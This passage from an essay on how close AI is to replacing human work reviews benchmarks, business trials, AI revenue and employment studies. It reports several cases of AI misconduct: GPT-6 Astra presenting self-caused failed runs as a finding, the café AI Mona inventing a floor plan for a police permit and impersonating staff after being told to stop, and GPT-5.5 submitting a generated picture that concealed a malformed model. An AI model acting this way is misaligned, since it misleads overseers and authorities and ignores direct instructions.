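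*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the best score from human judges had risen to 74% by February 2026, for GPT-5.2 Pro. Wiblin reports a much higher figure for Fable 5 from the middle of the year, when AI judges preferred the human's work less than 5% of the time. However, the Center for AI Safety has found that AI judges can score new models far too high. It built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from people.

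One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how this can happen. It included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file to see the problem. Documents and spreadsheets are easier for an AI to inspect, so the error on GDPval may be smaller. Wiblin also points out that less than a year earlier, AI judges still preferred the human work, so the models have surely improved. But the 95% from AI judges can't be compared directly with the 74% from professionals.

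### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the freelance projects and about 39% on GDPval in 2025, so the difference must come from the tests themselves. Length may not explain it, even though the average freelance project took 29 hours and the average GDPval task took seven. The Center for AI Safety found that the newer models it tested did no worse on projects that took people longer. These models failed at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving video game, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours.

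The kind of work matters more. The Remote Labor Index excluded projects that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, which removed much ordinary programming and left a lot of video, design and 3D modelling. Over half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and most of the finished work is text or office files. AI models have generally been better with text than with images and sound, and even on the Remote Labor Index, their successes included writing and simple coding.

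A freelance project is also a whole job, often with several files that have to match. An agent that produces nine good drawings and one that contradicts them may have nothing a client would pay for. Stricter marking probably doesn't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, since it can pass work of slightly worse quality than the professional's, while GDPval counts even acceptable work as a loss if the professional's version is better.

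The gap in scores has lasted because these differences between the tests remain. In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the freelance projects. A few months later, Fable 5 beat or matched people on nearly all GDPval tasks, at least according to AI judges, but still failed 84% of the freelance projects. A consultancy that mostly writes reports would learn more from the GDPval result, and an animation studio would learn more from the freelance one. Neither result measures how much of the economy AI can automate.

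Other evidence suggests the weak areas will improve gradually. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks. They found that AI had mostly improved continuously across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But they studied only text tasks that a language model could plausibly help with, so this may not apply to the visual work that keeps scores on the Remote Labor Index low.

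### How long a task can be

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, running the model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 214 minutes. METR published those figures in January 2026, before a correction that lowered recent results by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer tell how far past that the best models have advanced.

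A 50% success rate is also too low for most employers. How much shorter the horizon becomes at 80% depends on how steeply the curve falls. Suppose that each time a task doubles in length, the odds of success halve. At the 50% horizon the odds are 1 to 1, at half that length they are 2 to 1, and at a quarter of it they are 4 to 1, which is an 80% success rate. METR's 2025 results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, fit this pattern. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then have these others:

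| Success rate | Odds of success | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | Just under 10 minutes |

If horizons keep doubling every four months, the 80% horizon will reach 16 hours in eight months, and the 99% horizon will reach it in a little over two years. Newer models may have flatter or steeper curves, and METR's measurements are most precise near 50%, so the bottom rows are only a rough guide.

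The curve also doesn't show the large differences between tasks of the same length. Wiblin reports that METR uses a rule of thumb internally that when a model's success rate is 50%, it always succeeds at about a third of the tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Retrying helps only with the middle group, so an employer who lets the model keep trying can raise the success rate to 67%, but people would still have to do the remaining third of the tasks.

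Wiblin gives two further reasons for caution. METR's tasks are cleanly specified and a computer can often check the answers, and AI improves fastest at this kind of work. The people METR timed had also never seen the code before. An employee who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time for some tasks, so a task METR rates at 16 hours could take the person whose job is at stake less than two.

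### Messier work

Office workers seldom get a clear brief with exactly the right files attached. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it had trouble working out what the task required.

APEX-Agents is a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, with the relevant files mixed in among unrelated ones. The best model scored 30% in February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, although the tasks take experts only about two hours. Some of the difficulty is artificial, because the designers used AI models to make the tasks harder. AA-Briefcase covers a month of work with thousands of disorganised files, and Wiblin reports that even Fable 5 met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

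Epoch AI has tried to automate its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026), a researcher there first tested AI on his own tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test in October. The organisation chose regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

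One of Astra's mistakes would have been especially hard to catch. While running a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Somebody who read only its conclusions would have been misled. The 65% figure also slightly understates what AI can do, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test when Fable 5.1 began to do it acceptably most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

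A similar split between execution and judgement appeared when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions from the AI conference NeurIPS. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), they report that agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering in two case studies, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they show why a model with a very long time horizon on software tasks may still be a poor researcher.

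### AI in charge of a business

Running a business is messier still, because nobody specifies the tasks. The simplest trial is a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model receives $500 and a virtual vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can. According to Wiblin, models used to finish with about $1,000 and by mid-2026 were making about $10,000. The simulation's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. Some newer models did worse than older ones because their training had made them less willing to use ruthless tactics, so a low score does not always mean low ability.

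In the AI Village, several models work on real projects, alone or together. They have raised $2,000 for charity, organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended, and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. Earlier models often forgot what they were doing. Newer ones are better but still spend too much time planning.

Andon Labs has put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, and it orders most of the food on time. It also ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no way to cook them. It invented a floor plan when it applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

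The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. These losses are hard to interpret without a similar human-run business for comparison, because many new cafés fail and San Francisco rents would strain any small shop. The models' behaviour is better evidence. Wiblin found that the shop's AI handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy.

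### Twenty tasks a week

A high average can still leave an employer needing somebody to check everything. Suppose a machine in the hospital pharmacy has 20 tasks to do each week and gets each one right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance of a week with no errors is:

0.95^20 = 36%

The machine makes at least one mistake in almost two weeks out of three, and the pharmacist has to check all 20 tasks to find it. To make no mistakes in 95% of weeks, it would have to get each task right about 99.7% of the time.

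The pattern of errors matters as much as the average. A machine that does 19 tasks perfectly and always fails at the twentieth also averages 95%. It never has an error-free week, but it is easy to work with because the pharmacist can do that task herself. A machine that gets everything wrong in one week out of 20 has the same average, and 95% of its weeks are error-free, but it could do great harm before anyone noticed. METR's rule of thumb suggests that real models have both predictable and unpredictable failures. The predictable ones are much cheaper to deal with if the employer knows which they are.

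People make mistakes too. A pharmacist who got each of 20 tasks right 95% of the time would have as few error-free weeks as the machine, so the fair comparison is with her real error rate, which tests seldom measure. The Remote Labor Index favours people by counting the professional's work as a success by definition, and the calculation of GPT-5's time savings favours them by assuming that experts never have to redo their own work.

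A good worker often knows when she is unsure and asks a colleague. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work and rarely reviewed it critically, so it added a second agent to review the work. Employers can cope with a fairly high error rate if the worker flags doubtful cases, but much less well if every answer is given with the same confidence.

Employers can also rearrange jobs so that AI does what it is good at. Brand and Burnham expect professionals to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were already combining freelance tasks in new ways around AI. This is strong evidence that AI can be worth a lot before it can do a whole job. It does less to counter the claim that such AI falls short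 of transformative AGI, because a job rearranged around AI's gaps still needs a person to fill them.

### What the tests leave out

| Test | Best result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators accepted 15.8% of projects (Fable 5, July 2026) | Physical work, teamwork, contact with clients, and work whose results take time to appear |
| GDPval | 74% wins or ties with human judges (by February 2026); over 95% for Fable 5 with AI judges | Physical work, conversation, specialised company software, unwritten knowledge, and working out what the task is |
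| METR's time horizons | At least 16 hours at 50% success (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | Most work outside software, and familiarity with a particular employer's code |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | 65% of requirements met (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) | Physical work and nearly all other workplaces |
| Andon Labs' café and shop | Both open, both losing money (mid-2026) | A human manager for comparison; at the café, baristas make the coffee |

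Physical work is the largest omission from these tests, even for the office jobs they cover. OpenAI chose GDPval's 44 occupations from a list of 831, partly because most of their work is done on a computer. It counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks. A model could therefore get a perfect score on GDPval and still be unable to do up to 40% of the work in some of these occupations. ARC-AGI-3's games, on which Astra did so well, involve no physical work either.

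Most of the tests provide context in advance, so they don't measure whether a model can acquire it. A pharmacist knows which doctor's handwriting to query and which patients forget their tablets, and no brief includes everything she knows. Models may get better at learning such things on the job, but a test that starts each task afresh can't measure this.

Responsibility is harder to build into a test. A freelancer who delivers a corrupt file has to repair it or lose the client, and a pharmacist who hands out the wrong drug may lose her licence, but a model that fails a benchmark task is just given the next one. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. In the Stockholm café, Mona could send the police an invented floor plan, but any penalty would have fallen on the people behind the business.

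## What use in the economy shows so far

Employers who pay for AI have judged it worth the money despite the gaps those tests show. Their spending, hiring and staff output give some idea of how close AI is to replacing most labour. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $1 for every $500 people worldwide earned from work.

### AI revenue and the world's wages

The International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive a little over half of the world's income, including what the self-employed earn from their own work. World output is roughly 120 trillion dollars a year, so labour income is about 60 trillion.

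AI companies usually quote a "run rate", which projects a recent month or quarter of revenue over a full year. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* puts OpenAI's run rate at about 50 billion dollars in September 2026 and Anthropic's at 65 billion at the end of July:

50 billion + 65 billion = 115 billion dollars

115 billion ÷ 60 trillion = 0.19%

Neither run rate comes from published accounts. Reuters got the Anthropic figure from one unnamed source. The OpenAI figure corrects an earlier one of almost $70 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) took that earlier figure from Axios, which also relied on unnamed sources. According to Business Today, investors had estimated OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, then added 70% when OpenAI told them how fast it was growing. The two companies count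 revenue differently, so the sum of their run rates is only approximate.

Anthropic's accounts give a firmer but older figure. In October it published its S-1, the prospectus American companies file before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $11.56 billion in the second quarter alone (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*). Four such quarters would bring in $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate Anthropic announced in May. Using $46 billion instead of $65 billion lowers the two companies' share of world labour income only from 0.19% to 0.16%.

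Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but most of it came from revaluing notes and other financing as the company's valuation rose. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Wiblin reports that its gross margin on serving models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, so customers were paying well above what the models cost to run.

Extrapolating this revenue can produce absurd results. Wiblin calculated in July that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, a factor of 85 a year, it would equal the whole world's output in early 2028. The rise from 47 billion in May to 65 billion at the end of July corresponds to a factor of only about four to seven a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also concluded that growth had slowed in the third quarter, though he expected it to pick up again.

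Revenue can greatly understate how much work AI does, because AI is often much cheaper than people. If all 115 billion dollars paid for work at 25 dollars per human-equivalent hour, it would buy 4.6 billion hours a year, less than half a percent of the trillion hours that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used as their scale for transformative AGI. At one dollar an hour, it would buy 115 billion hours, more than a tenth of that scale. Nobody knows the average price, so nobody can calculate from revenue alone how many hours of work AI does.

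The total also leaves out Google, Chinese companies and everyone who runs a free model on their own computers. OpenAI said its products reached more than a billion people a week, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. Many of those people pay nothing. But some of the revenue comes from failed attempts, or from things that nobody would have hired a person to do.

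He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the records of one software company. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its code changes as written by AI and spent 856 dollars a month per developer on its main AI tool. That is less than 5% of the cost of an engineer paid 120 dollars an hour, or about 19,000 dollars a month. The company still needed its engineers, so the 90% figure overstates how much of their job AI had taken over.

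### From more code to more software

The company was unusually well placed to benefit from AI coding tools. It paid for them without limiting their use, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the product. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

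Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. But that increase also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

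The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

The extra output does not seem to come from developers gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But output rose by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, where the gain could have been due to chance.

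Someone also had to review this code. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company moved much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but that measure would not capture faults that take a long time to cause trouble.

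In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, until software reached users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

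| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits, or saved sets of related changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases, or finished versions for users | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The 30% comes entirely from the first two generations of tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly.

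Released software may not be useful to anybody. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have discovered them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where some of the gains may be.

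The study measured developers who had already adopted AI, so slow uptake by individuals can't explain the gap between commits and releases. Later stages of the work must have limited releases, as the bottleneck model predicts. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, so more code does little to make up for a shortage of people to test and finish it.

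But organisations can be slow to adopt AI even when their staff are not. Demirer told Eastwood that the findings reflected ways of working designed before AI, and he suggested smaller teams and more effort on the final stages. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers needed about nine months of use to double their output, and reviewers then became the bottleneck. The company eased the bottleneck by changing its review process, which suggests that some bottlenecks last only until an employer reorganises. Others will last until AI can do the remaining work, and neither study can show how many of each there are.

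### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% said they did, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published figures in August 2026 that show a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months. The 2023 question was narrower, so some of the increase since then comes from the change in wording.

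The survey counts each business once, whatever its size, and most businesses are small. Adoption looks much higher among workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly half of workers use AI. Adoption is also higher among large companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over 12 months.

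That amount is less than one year's pay for our 60-dollar-an-hour pharmacist, so a giant company can pass the threshold while using very little AI. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each brought in at least 10 million dollars, a much more serious commitment. None of these figures measures how much of a company's work AI does, because a business counts as a user whether AI writes nearly all its code or drafts one email a week.

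### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment has grown even in the occupations where AI is most useful, which suggests that AI is not yet replacing labour widely. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6%. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that a language model might do or speed up.

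Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because they dismissed those they had. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant.

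Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and other economists doubt that it did. The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released. He thinks remote work is a more likely cause. The New York Fed found that companies were less willing to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, perhaps because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Employ America adds that recent graduates were already losing ground to other workers in 2021, when hardly any employers used generative AI.

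These objections have some merit, but they don't fully explain the gap. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for remote work and interest rates, and when they leave out technology firms. It also kept widening until mid-2026, long after the sudden move to remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

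The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives a different argument against AI as the cause. Unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This is good evidence that something besides AI has weakened the job market for young people. But it doesn't rule out an additional effect in exposed jobs, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers with other young workers, who faced the same weak market.

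AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations, though nobody has established by how much. Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, it would be far from replacing most labour. The effect would be limited to one age group in some occupations, which would still employ most of the young people they would have employed without AI.

### Robotaxis, warehouses and humanoid robots

The contest's definition of AGI includes physical work, and robots' most visible progress in such work has been in driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, said in early 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. If a human driver completes 80 rides a week, this is the work of about 5,000 drivers. Even ten times as many rides would replace only about 50,000 drivers. People still clean and charge the cars, and remote staff advise them in confusing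 situations. The cars also serve only areas that Waymo has prepared for, consistent with LeCun's complaint that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions.

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, at a time when it employed about 1.5 million people. Most of these robots carry shelves or move and sort packages, while people still handle many of the goods that vary in shape and softness. Robots that each do part of a job can make a warehouse much more productive, even if they can't run it alone.

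Humanoid robots, which could in principle work wherever people do, are at a much earlier stage. In November 2025 the manufacturer Agility Robotics said that its robot Digit had moved 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Digit had been doing this one simple, repetitive task there for a paying customer since mid-2024. It averaged about 270 containers per working day, which a person moving one a minute would finish in under five hours.

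There are also far fewer robots than replacing human labour would require. Factories installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that transformative AGI would require about 40 million robots a year, or 74 times as many. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat programmed movements, so they could not do most of the jobs in that calculation. All these fleets have probably grown since the companies and the federation published their figures, but they would have to become many times larger to matter on that scale.

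### Why employment can lag behind ability

This evidence is months old. The payroll records end in June 2026 and the software company's records end in April. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so neither dataset includes any effect it has had on jobs or output.

Employment would fall slowly even if a machine could do a whole job. Suppose a machine could do everything hospital pharmacists do, and every hospital stopped hiring them but dismissed nobody. If 10% left each year, 90% would still be employed after one year and 81% after two. Someone who looked only at total employment might conclude that the machine was not very capable.

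With no new hiring, there would be no pharmacists aged 22 to 25 within four years, because all of them would have grown older, while the number in their forties would hardly change at first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mainly by hiring less, so they would expect to see an effect among young workers first even if AI were equally good at older workers' jobs. The lack of a gap among experienced workers is therefore weak evidence that AI can't replace them. But fewer young hires are also weak evidence that it can, because employers cut hiring in downturns too, and some may expect more from AI than it can yet do.

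High revenue can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the world has 30 million programmers who earn an average of $60,000 a year, and AI companies sell them tools for a third of their pay. The companies would collect $600 billion a year, over five times their current combined run rate, even if their AI did no other kind of work. Something like this may already be happening on a smaller scale. Coding software drove part of OpenAI's recent growth, and Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

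The evidence that AI is replacing workers generally would be much stronger if employment fell across many unrelated occupations and at all ages while the same industries produced at least as much as before. That had not happened in ADP's records by June 2026, when more people worked in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than when ChatGPT was released.
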